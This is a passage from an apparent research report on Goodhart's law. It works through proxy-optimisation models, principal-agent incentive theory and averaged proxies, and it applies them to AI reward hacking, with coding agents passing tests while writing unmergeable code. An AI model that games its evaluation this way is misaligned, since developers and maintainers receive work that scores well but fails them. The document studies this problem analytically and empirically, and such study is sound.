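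The objection is sound, but a version of Theorem 2 survives it. The argument from compactness to loss needs compactness only at the chosen level v. Neth's bounded utility fails this condition at v = 0 but meets it at every level above 0, so the argument still works for all of those levels. If the floor of w is below about −4.32, maximising m takes true utility under 0.5, and if the floor is −20, true utility ends within a millionth of zero. The surviving version of the theorem concludes that the loss may be nearly as large as possible, which is all "no limit" can mean for a bounded utility.

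### When the floor prevents harm

Neth's other objection concerns the lower bounds. He again uses the school example with true utility m + w. Compactness holds, yet maximising the test score harms only the school that starts at (3, 3) and slightly helps the one that starts at (2, 2). The second school avoids harm because the head teacher cannot push w below zero.

If the floor were at another level b, true utility would end at log₂(20 − 2^b) + b. The table shows how the harm changes with b.

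| Floor of w | True utility after maximising m | Harm from (2, 2) | Harm from (3, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| −1 | 3.29 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| −5 | −0.68 | 4.68 | 6.68 |

Optimising the proxy becomes harmful for the school at (2, 2) once the floor is below about −0.26, and for the school at (3, 3) once the floor is below 2. Compactness holds in every row, so we cannot use it to predict which schools will be harmed. Neth concludes that Theorem 2 shows only what would happen if floors were low, and so does not explain why proxies fail when floors are not low.

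How low the floor is depends on the attribute, and neither paper offers a way to estimate it. Some attributes have an obvious floor, such as the number of debating societies at a school, which cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 should worry us most for attributes such as trust, safety and mental health, which can get much worse than they are under ordinary bad management. We may have no records of how bad they can get.

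### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that take the floors as given. Both rely on Theorem 1, which shows that the proxy's optimum leaves every unmeasured attribute at its floor, so they only need to specify when that outcome is bad.

**Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its floor. Then no state that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility, so the shortfall is greater than zero.

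Minimal Balance is a modest requirement. Even if there are many unmeasured attributes, only one has to be worth raising above the bare minimum. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, with the proxy representing only some of them. In these terms, Minimal Balance means that a good bargain among all the parties would leave at least one unrepresented party with something. The condition also requires little of the utility function. We need to be able to say which states are best, but we don't have to put numbers on states or rank them all.

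Minimal Balance can still fail if the unmeasured attributes take a lot of time for the true utility they add. Suppose that the school's constraint is 2^m + 2^(w+3) ≤ 20 and that true utility is 2m + w. Even the lowest level of w, zero, now uses 8 units of time. Spending more time on w adds less true utility than spending it on m, so the best school leaves w at zero and raises m to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58. A head teacher who looks only at the test score makes the same choice. Compactness holds in this example but Minimal Balance does not, and the reverse is true in the example with the bounded utility, so neither condition implies the other.

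Even when Minimal Balance holds, optimising the proxy may improve on the starting state, as it does for the school at (2, 2). **Actual Balance**, the condition from the previous section, rules this out. It requires that some unmeasured attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. It also implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the starting state, which is better than every feasible state with all the unmeasured attributes at their floors.

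The school at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because its true utility is 6, and no feasible school with w at zero has a true utility above 4.25. The school at (2, 2) does not satisfy it, because its true utility is only 4. Actual Balance therefore separates the two schools correctly in this example, which compactness could not do.

With several unmeasured attributes, however, Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. In the ranking system with squares, optimising the proxy lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1. But if only well-being falls to zero and the other three attributes share the budget, each of them reaches 5.77 and true utility rises to 17.3. The same is true for diversity, so Actual Balance fails even though optimising the proxy does harm.

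A weaker condition is enough, namely that the start is better than every feasible state in which *all* the unmeasured attributes are at their floors. The best such ranking has a true utility of 14.1, so the condition holds and correctly predicts harm. Neth's informal explanation is that minimising everything outside the proxy would make things worse, which fits this weaker condition better than it fits his formal condition.

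In either version, the condition is only as plausible as the claim that the status quo is reasonably good. Neth supports that claim with Chesterton's fence, the principle that one should not remove a fence before finding out why someone put it up. The world may be far from ideal, but things are often as they are for a reason, and many unmeasured attributes are in decent shape. This argument is persuasive for a university department whose members already care about the significance of their papers. It is weaker for an institution that has neglected both the measured and the unmeasured attributes, since maximising almost anything might improve it.

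The condition comes close to assuming what it should prove. Given Theorem 1, "maximising the proxy will make things worse" follows almost directly from "every state with the unmeasured attributes at their floors is worse than now". The condition is still useful in practice, because a ministry can judge whether it holds without predicting how head teachers will respond to the test or how quickly.

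### Harm and catastrophe

The balance conditions determine whether there is a loss, but not how large. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) that theoretical work on misaligned AI often compares an outcome only with the best achievable one. From that comparison, you cannot tell a mildly disappointing result from a disaster. They credit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with plotting their results against no optimisation, which at least shows whether the robot did harm.

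They measure the harm against two reference values. The *baseline value* is what the world would be worth over time if nobody deployed the agent. It differs slightly from the true utility of the starting state, because people would have gone on improving things. In a toy example on a grid, the baseline value is 7.8, with 4.1 from the starting state and 3.7 from later improvement. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. They define it formally using the simplest probability distribution over courses of events that is independent of human preferences.

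The computer game Minecraft, in which players build structures out of blocks, gives an idea of what this means. If a player has spent months building a city, the baseline is a city that keeps getting better. The orthogonal value is roughly that of a world in which every block is random. All the work is gone, but the result is still much better than a city that a malicious builder has designed to horrify the player. An outcome V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

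V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

An outcome at the baseline has η = 0, and one that undoes everything people have achieved has η = 1. Cross and colleagues are stricter, and call a proxy "catastrophic" without qualification only if it takes true utility to its lowest possible value. Driving the omitted attributes to their minimums usually leaves true utility above that value, because the measured attributes are high.

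We can use the η scale to compare the two versions of the ranking system. For simplicity, we assume that the baseline value is the starting true utility, 16, and that the orthogonal value, the worth of a ranking unrelated to anyone's preferences, is 0. With squared costs, optimising the proxy lowers true utility to 14.1, about 12% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. With doubling costs, optimising the same proxy lowers true utility to 0 or below once the floors on diversity and well-being are as low as about −6, so the outcome is fully catastrophic whatever the baseline was.

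*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows, in a different model, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designer's proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward.

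## How much is lost when effort can move from unmeasured to measured work?

So far the optimiser has pursued the proxy regardless of the effect on everything else that matters. A teacher on performance pay is less single-minded, because extra work tires her and she may want to teach well anyway. Economists study her situation with *multitask models*, in which a principal (here the ministry) pays an agent (the teacher) who divides her effort among several tasks, some of them unmeasured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over this kind of pay for teachers. In these models the principal chooses how strongly to reward the proxy, and the agent's total effort can change.

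### The linear case

The list a gives the teacher's effort on each task. Her work is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, and the measure equals g·a. She receives a fixed salary plus b for every unit of the measure. Her payoff is this pay minus |a|²/2 for her effort, so each further hour on a task is more tiring than the last.

She therefore maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2, which gives a = bg. The pay rate b affects how much effort she makes but not how she divides it, which depends only on the measure.

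True utility in this model is the *surplus*, f·a − |a|²/2, which is the value of the work minus what the effort costs the teacher. Pay cancels out because it only passes from one party to the other. If we substitute a = bg, the surplus is

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

This is highest when b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). A ministry that could dictate effort directly would choose a = f and get |f|²/2. The best pay rate therefore achieves the fraction

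(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

of the ideal surplus, where θ is the angle between f and g.

Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), and the test covers only the first, so g = (1, 0). The best pay rate is 1. The teacher puts one unit of effort into the tested task and none into the other, for a surplus of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Ideally she would put one unit into each, for a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1. The angle between f and g is 45°, and half the surplus is lost.

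The disc example had the same angle but lost only 29% because the amount of effort was fixed. If |a| cannot exceed some limit R, maximising the measure gives a value of R|f|cos θ, against an ideal of R|f|, so the fraction kept is cos θ, which is the √(k/n) of the disc. When effort can vary, misdirected effort is also worth less per unit, so the ministry buys less of it. At the best pay rate, |a| is |f|cos θ instead of |f|. The direction and the amount of effort each reduce the surplus by a factor of cos θ, so the fraction kept is cos²θ. A measure that covers a quarter of what matters therefore keeps only a quarter of the surplus, instead of the half it would keep if effort were fixed.

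These fractions assume the ministry sets the best rate. In the school example, a rate of 2 reduces the surplus to zero, and a rate of 3 reduces it to −1.5.

### Distortion and risk

The cosine comes from the economist George Baker. His paper *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk, and treats many problems in the design of pay as trade-offs between the two. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, credits Baker with the cosine and squares it to give the share of the surplus directly.

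Risk matters because measures are noisy and most people dislike uncertain pay. If the noise has variance σ² and the agent's aversion to risk is r, the best pay rate falls to f·g/(|g|² + rσ²), and the share of the ideal surplus becomes

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²).

With rσ² = 1, the school in the example gets a quarter of the ideal surplus. A perfectly reliable test would raise this to a half. The other half would still be lost because of what the test leaves out.

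Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss an earlier model of Baker's, in which the agent can tell which situation he is in but the principal cannot. The agent then works too hard in some situations and too little in others. They point out that this is the same problem with situations in place of tasks, and that the principal again does best to weaken the incentive.

The linear model produces a shortfall, but the best pay rate never does harm. Without performance pay the teacher does no work, so there is no unmeasured work for the test to displace. Effort can move between tasks only if the teacher would do some of each without performance pay and the tasks compete for her energy.

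### Tasks that compete

Suppose she already does a fair amount of both kinds of teaching because she likes the job. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes from that starting point in tested and untested work, and let these changes cost her

(x₁² + x₂² + 2c·x₁x₂) / 2.

The number c lies between −1 and 1. More of one task makes the other more tiring when c is positive and less tiring when c is negative. If the ministry pays b per unit of tested work, she does x₁ = b/(1 − c²) more of it, and her untested work changes by −c times that amount. Both tasks are still worth 1 per unit.

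| c | Change in untested work per extra unit of tested work | Best pay rate | Share of the ideal gain | Change in surplus if the rate stays at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | +1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 5% | −2.11 |

The angle between f and g is 45° in every row, so cos²θ alone would give 50% throughout. Budde shows that this formula can be wrong with an example that reverses the first row, so that only one task is valuable but the measure counts both. The formula gives one half, but the correct share is three quarters. He concludes that a measure should be judged by the effort it brings about, not by how closely it resembles the goal.

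The last column shows harm as this report defines it. A ministry that sets its pay rate as if the tasks were independent gains nothing when c is 0.5, and when c is 0.9 it does worse than if it had left pay alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule. Leaving risk aside, the best rate is the value of the measured task minus a deduction for the unmeasured work that the incentive displaces. In the table this comes to 1 − c. If untested work were worth three times as much, the best rate would be 1 − 3c, which is negative once c passes one third, meaning that the ministry should pay teachers to do less test preparation.

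### When the best incentive is none

As c approaches 1, the best pay rate approaches zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the stronger result that the best rate can be exactly zero, using the example of a homeowner hiring a building contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Although delays are common and disruptive, home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, whereas commercial construction contracts often do.

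Their Proposition 1 says that the best linear contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, under these conditions:

- The contractor's cost depends only on his total hours, so an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other.
- He is willing to work some positive number of hours without any incentive, and will divide them as the owner asks.
- The unmeasured work is essential, so that a job with none of it is worth nothing, however punctual.

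Any reward for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on it pay the worker more than an hour spent on anything else. Since both hours take the same effort, he puts all his time into finishing early, and the job is worth nothing. If the owner penalises punctuality instead, the worker neglects it completely and also works fewer hours. If the owner pays him a fixed sum, he has no reason to prefer either task, so he follows the owner's instructions.

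Suppose he is happy to work 10 hours, and the job is worth the product of the hours spent on the two tasks. With a fixed fee, he splits his time evenly and the owner gets 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus of even one penny for punctuality, he spends all his hours on punctuality and the owner gets nothing. If the job were worth the *sum* of the hours, ten hours on punctuality alone would be worth as much as an even split, and a bonus would help because he would work some extra hours. So the third condition matters as much as the first.

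A second proposition replaces that condition with an easier one to meet. The value of the work is now the sum of current output and the upkeep of the employer's assets, and nobody can measure the upkeep. A fixed wage is best for an employee if splitting the hours he would willingly work between the two tasks produces more surplus than he could produce by doing only one of them, however hard he worked. This resembles the weaker form of Actual Balance in the previous section.

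Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms behave this way. Among electronics manufacturers, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but they are associations, and firms that use different contracts may differ in other ways.

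An employer who can't measure everything has other options besides a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that firms should hire managers who care more than the firm does about the poorly measured work, and that firms can then safely pay them for results on the well-measured work.

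### The model applied to AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the developer of an AI system as the principal and the system as the agent. The measure is whatever scores the system's output, such as human ratings, automatic checks or a reward model (a network trained to predict ratings). They assume that the output has N qualities, that the evaluation covers only K of them, and that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation. They also assume that the system has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each.

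They also assume that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. Write vᵢ for what quality i is worth to the developer and rᵢ for the weight that the evaluation gives it. The system's own weight on the quality is

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)vᵢ if the evaluation covers it,
- (1 − λ)vᵢ if it does not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goals, drives the system's behaviour. The *distortion index* Dᵢ is the system's weight on quality i divided by vᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every quality outside the evaluation and is higher for every quality inside. Since all the qualities share one budget, the system puts less effort into the unevaluated ones than the developer would want.

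Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, one of them is evaluated at its true worth, and λ = 0.5. The indices are then 1 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated quality and 20% into the other, instead of splitting it equally. The developer loses about 5% of the best achievable value.

The argument so far is sound, but two of the paper's further claims are not. Wang and Huang read an index below 1 on an evaluated quality as a sign of under-investment. Under a fixed budget, whether a quality receives too little effort depends only on how its index compares with the others. If the evaluation gave the first quality a weight of 0.9, its index would be 0.95, yet it would still receive 78% of the effort.

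The other claim concerns AI systems that use tools. Each new tool can interact with all the earlier ones, so the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers tends to zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion must then keep getting worse, but in the square-root example the loss rises and then falls. With equal weights and λ = 0.9, it is 23% when the evaluation covers half of the qualities, 42% when it covers a tenth, 23% again when it covers a hundredth, and zero when it covers none. At very low coverage, so few qualities attract extra effort that most of the budget goes to the rest, which the system divides as the developer would want. The loss keeps growing as coverage shrinks only if λ is exactly 1, which the paper excludes.

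The result at zero coverage follows from this model's strong assumption that a system ignoring its evaluation would divide its effort perfectly. Evaluation can then only make the division worse or leave it unchanged. The linear model instead assumes that an agent without a reward does nothing. A language model fits neither assumption, because it has already learnt some good habits and some bad ones from its training text before anyone rewards it for passing tests.

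The fixed budget is also open to question. Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning may improve several qualities at once, in which case effort aimed at evaluated qualities would also benefit unevaluated ones. They suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no experiments.

### Code that passes tests and code that people would merge

Programming offers a way to check the prediction. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers either merge it or ask for changes. Automatic tests can show whether the new code works, but they reveal little about whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. Developers use such tests to compare coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code on their own) and to reward them in training.

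METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, never saw the tests, which the original programmers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed them in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions closely and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

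| Fault | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The staff estimated that the four passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, though these are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task.

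METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a larger sample and better judges. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with tests. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed each model's score as a percentage of the human score.

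On that scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the submissions that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for inconsistent maintainers. They rejected some for poor style, but others because the code broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

METR counted every submission that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In a small check, it found an exception in only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that reject valid solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the problem never specified. If such cases are common, the 24-point gap is too large, but the finding about submissions that passed is unaffected.

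The five models, all from 2024 or 2025, had one attempt each and no feedback. In ordinary use, people choose which tasks to hand over and can ask for revisions. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rate was 84% for documentation and 55% for changes meant to make programs faster.

Merging is also a proxy, since a maintainer who reads a change may miss some of its effects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged fixes in which an agent had tried to make a program faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

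### Diverted effort or unrewarded quality?

METR's results fit the prediction that unevaluated qualities end up worse than people want, but they don't show that agents took effort away from those qualities. An agent that never learnt to write good documentation would produce the same gap as one that stopped writing it in order to pass more tests. To tell the two apart, we would have to check whether the unmeasured quality falls within a single system as the reward for passing tests rises.

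The limited indirect evidence weakly suggests that documentation and formatting were poor because nobody rewarded them, not because passing the tests took effort away from them. If passing had taken effort away, the submissions that passed in 2025 should have been worse in those respects than the ones that failed, but they were about as bad. However, only four submissions passed, and their tasks may have been easier.

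In the 2026 comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. However, the newer model may be more capable all round, or its developer may have started to reward good style directly, and either would hide a trade-off.

METR also thinks that better instructions would probably fix many of the faults. It did not test whether an agent asked for proper documentation would write it and still pass as many tests. If so, the agent was not on the Pareto frontier before, and could have written the documentation without passing fewer tests.

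A direct experiment would train several copies of one model with different-sized rewards for passing tests, including one copy with no such reward, and give every copy the same computing budget for each task. Maintainers would then judge whether the code was fit to merge, without knowing which copy wrote it. If the rewarded copies' code was less fit to merge than the unrewarded copy's, effort had moved from unmeasured work to passing tests. If it was equally fit to merge but passed more tests, the reward had merely failed to make it more fit to merge.

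## How far does knowing the distribution of the unmeasured variables help?

Knowing the distribution of the unmeasured variables helps most when whoever is optimising the proxy can't change those variables. A parent choosing a school from a list is in this position, whereas a contractor or a coding agent can take effort away from work that nobody measures. Suppose the parent has the ministry's old records, which show how the unmeasured attributes w vary among schools with the same score m, but she can't see w for any school on her list.

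### The best guide for someone who cannot see w

We write W, with a capital, for unmeasured attributes whose values are unknown but whose distribution is known. The averaged proxy is

A(m) = E[u(m, W) | m],

the expected true utility of an option given its measured attributes. To find A(70), the parent takes every school in the records that scored 70, works out the true utility of each one, and averages the results.

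No rule that uses only the scores does better on average. Suppose that some rule picks a school with score m. The rule had nothing to go on except the scores, so its pick tells us nothing more about W at that school, and the school's expected true utility is A(m). The same is true of any other school the rule might have picked, so its expected result can't be higher than the highest A on the list. The parent reaches that value by picking the school with the highest A. (If the schools' unmeasured attributes are related, for example because neighbouring schools share teachers, she has to average given all the scores on the list. The argument is otherwise the same.)

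This answers the question that Miguel raised in the comments under *Constructing Goodhart*, about which proxy to use when true utility is the product mw and only m is known. Since m is known, it comes out of the average:

A(m) = m × E[W | m].

If W has the same distribution at every m and a positive average, A ranks the options exactly as m does, so the raw proxy is the best guide. If that average is negative, the best option is the one with the lowest m. If W tends to fall as m rises, the best option may lie in between. So we can't find the right proxy from the formula for true utility alone.

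### The quarter disc with a known distribution

In the quarter disc, m² + w² is at most 2. If we draw states uniformly from it, then at any given m the unmeasured attribute is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and √(2 − m²), so its average is half of √(2 − m²). When true utility is the sum m + w, the averaged proxy is

A(m) = m + ½√(2 − m²).

Its slope is 1 − m/(2√(2 − m²)), which is zero when m² = 8/5, or m ≈ 1.265.

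| m | Range of w | Range of true utility | Averaged proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 1.41 | 0 to 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.50 |
| 1.265 | 0 to 0.63 | 1.26 to 1.90 | 1.58 |
| 1.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.50 |
| 1.414 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Maximising m gives a value of 1.41, and maximising the averaged proxy gives an expected value of 1.58. The best state in the disc, m = w = 1, is worth 2, but a chooser who can't see w shouldn't aim for m = 1, because w averages only 0.5 there and the expected value is 1.5.

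When utility is the product mw, the averaged proxy is ½m√(2 − m²). This peaks at m = 1, where expected utility is 0.5, whereas maximising m gives a utility of zero.

### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

Averaging also corrects what the chooser expects to get. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. As a remedy, they propose Bayesian estimates, which combine each measurement with what was known beforehand.

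The averaged proxy is an estimate of this kind. *AISC team report* (2023), from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, proves that the proxy's average still matches the average true utility after maximisation. This doesn't hold for an unadjusted estimate, because choosing the highest estimate also favours errors that make an estimate too high.

Suppose a hundred schools have true utilities with a standard deviation of 1, and the ministry's estimate adds an error with the same standard deviation, both normally distributed. The highest estimate will be about 3.5 above the mean, but that school's true utility will be only about 1.8 above it. The averaged proxy halves every estimate's distance from the mean, so it correctly predicts 1.8 but leaves the same school in first place.

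Knowing the distribution can change the choice if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose true utility has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A small school has an estimate of 8 with an error of standard deviation 2, and a large school has an estimate of 7 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The averaged proxy is 5.6 for the small school and 6.6 for the large one, so the parent should choose the large school despite its lower estimate.

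### The value of seeing everything

Even the best guess based on m can be wrong about a particular school. To measure the remaining loss, we let a stand for an option and u(a, W) for its true utility. A chooser who could see W would take the best option every time and get E[max u(a, W)]. The one who can't see it has to settle on a single option, and the best she can expect is max E[u(a, W)]. Her expected shortfall is therefore

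E[max u(a, W)] − max E[u(a, W)],

with each maximum taken over the options a. Decision theorists call this difference the *value of perfect information*, because it is the most that she should pay to see W before choosing.

Suppose school A is certainly worth 6, while school B is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8. B's average is 5.5, so the parent picks A and gets 6. If she could visit B first, she would get 8 half the time and 6 otherwise, an average of 7, so the visit is worth up to 1 unit of utility. Neth's rule about when finding the true utility is worthwhile still applies, with the expected shortfall replacing the shortfall.

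The expected shortfall of any other rule that uses only m also includes the gap between the highest averaged proxy on the list and the averaged proxy of the option the rule picks. In the disc, this gap is 1.58 − 1.41 = 0.17 for someone who maximises m. Averaging removes this gap, but only more information can reduce the rest of the shortfall.

The remaining gain from seeing w depends on how the options vary together. Suppose a single hidden number t, between 0 and 1, sets w to t√(2 − m²) for every option in the disc. A chooser who knew t could reach √(2(1 + t²)), which averages 1.62 if every t is equally likely. The averaged proxy already gets 1.58, so knowing t adds only 0.04. Now suppose instead that each of a great many options has its own independent t. One of them will lie very close to (1, 1), so seeing w adds about 0.42. The averaged proxy is identical in both cases, so the parent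 can't tell from it how much she is missing.

If her child's present school is on the list, though, the averaged proxy of the school she picks is at least as high as that of the present one. The expected harm is therefore never positive, but the school she picks may still turn out to be worse.

### A bound on the shortfall

The value of perfect information has a simple upper limit when very large surprises are rare enough. Let D be the difference between an option's true utility and its average. D is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if

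E[e^(tD)] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2) for every number t.

This means that large deviations are roughly no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Normally distributed deviations meet the condition, and so do any that stay within an interval of width 2σ.

Suppose there are n options, and each has a deviation D(a) that is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. The best option's true utility is at most the highest average plus the largest deviation, so the value of perfect information is at most E[max D(a)]. To bound this, we take any t > 0. Because the exponential function curves upwards,

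e^(t·E[max D(a)]) ≤ E[e^(t·max D(a))].

The largest of n positive numbers is never more than their sum, so the right-hand side is at most the sum of the n terms E[e^(tD(a))], and therefore at most n·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t yields

E[max D(a)] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals

σ√(2 ln n).

The options need not be independent. The table compares the bound with the exact value when all the options have the same average and their deviations are independent and normal.

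| Number of options | Bound | Exact value for equal averages and normal deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ | 4.86σ |

A parent choosing among 100 schools ends up, on average, within about 3.0σ of the best one, and raising the number of schools to a million less than doubles that bound. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising a proxy could lower true utility by any amount if the floors were low enough. Here the optimiser can't change w, and the loss is only what the chooser misses by not knowing which option drew a high w.

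The shortfall is often well below the bound, because an option with a low average seldom turns out to be the best. For two options with independent normal deviations, each with standard deviation σ, the value of perfect information is 0.56σ if their averages are equal and 0.05σ if the averages are 2σ apart.

The scale σ refers to true utility, so it is large when the unmeasured attributes matter a lot, even if they vary little. The bound also requires thin tails. With heavier tails, selecting on an unadjusted proxy can fail in another way, discussed in a later section.

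### When the distribution is slightly wrong

So far the chooser has known the exact distribution of W. Suppose instead that her beliefs are off by δ in *total variation*, meaning the probability she gives any event differs from the correct one by at most δ. Suppose also that true utility always lies in a range of width R. Her estimate of an option's expected utility is then wrong by at most δR, since the worst possible error moves a probability of δ from the best outcome to the worst.

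She may overrate the option she picks by up to δR and underrate the best one by up to δR, so the expected utility of her pick is at most 2δR below the highest available.

The loss can reach this limit. Suppose a school is worth either 0 or 10. School A has a 50% chance of being worth 10 and school B has a 60% chance, but the parent believes that both have a 55% chance. Her beliefs are off by δ = 0.05, and if she chooses A, she loses 1 unit of expected utility, which equals the limit of 2 × 0.05 × 10.

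This is reassuring if both δ and R are small, but R is large whenever an unmeasured attribute can get very bad. If the worst outcome is 1,000 units below the best, an error of one percentage point can cause a loss of 20 units.

The error δ must also be small at the particular values of m on the list. Records that are right about 99% of schools may be completely wrong about the 1% with the highest scores, which are often the ones a chooser considers most seriously. *AISC team report* argues similarly that the best actions for an AI system tend to lie away from the region where designers have plenty of data, so the system has to rely heavily on its prior assumptions about them. In a simulation, the team mixed safe actions, for which the proxy was a good guide, with unsafe ones, for which it was nearly useless. An agent with estimated beliefs about true utility still had problems because of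 the unsafe actions. The team describes this as a second level of Goodhart's law, since the agent is now maximising a proxy for the averaged proxy.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves predictable disappointment. It does if the prior is correct, but nothing guarantees that. A Bayesian can watch a long run of estimates come out too high and still not correct the bias if the prior rules it out. Demski would rather require *calibration*, which means that no one could improve the estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down. However, an agent becomes calibrated by seeing the outcomes of many similar cases, so calibration doesn't help with extreme values it has rarely seen.

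### When averaging changes nothing

The parent had records in which someone had established w, but an AI designer may have nothing like that. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Stuart Armstrong asks what someone can do if they know only that the proxy differs from the true utility.

Let p be the proxy, u the true utility, and g = u − p the gap between them. The designer doesn't know g but has a probability distribution over its possible forms. Suppose this distribution is symmetric, so that every possible gap g is as likely as −g. The average gap is then zero, so the expected true utility of any policy equals its proxy value. The optimiser therefore maximises p, as it would without any information about the gap.

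Armstrong argues that our uncertainty about g, the gap between true utility and the proxy, isn't symmetric. Suppose a factory makes nails and the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. Then g is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. If g had the opposite sign, true utility would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. People who worry about Goodhart's law expect hard optimisation of the proxy to make things worse, and that expectation is information about g.

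In symbols, they expect the starting policy to have a higher true utility than the policy that maximises p. Since u = p + g, this means that

g(start) − g(top) > p(top) − p(start),

where "top" is the policy that maximises p. In words, moving from the start to the top must lower the gap by more than it raises the proxy. If a gap meets this condition, its mirror image doesn't, so the remaining gaps no longer cancel, and the optimiser maximises the proxy plus their average. A more capable optimiser can raise p further, which makes the condition stricter.

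A small example shows how the condition can change the optimiser's choice. The starting policy has a proxy value of 4 and no gap. A moderate policy has a proxy value of 7 and a gap of +2 or −2, and the top policy has a proxy value of 10 and a gap of +8 or −8. If each sign is equally likely, the top policy scores highest on the averaged proxy. But if we add the condition that the starting policy is better than the top policy, the top policy's gap must be −8, so it is worth only 2. If the moderate policy's gap always has the same sign as the top policy's, the moderate policy is worth 5, and the optimiser picks it.

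The final step relies on the two gaps being related. One commenter under Armstrong's post objected that, without such a relation, an agent will find a different policy with a very high proxy value. In the example, suppose there is also a policy with a proxy value of 9.9 and a gap of +8 or −8 that is independent of the others. Its average is still 9.9, so the optimiser picks it, and the condition has almost no effect. The commenter suggested assuming that the start is better than every policy with too high a proxy value, but added that this might only be a complicated way of telling the agent to settle for good enough.

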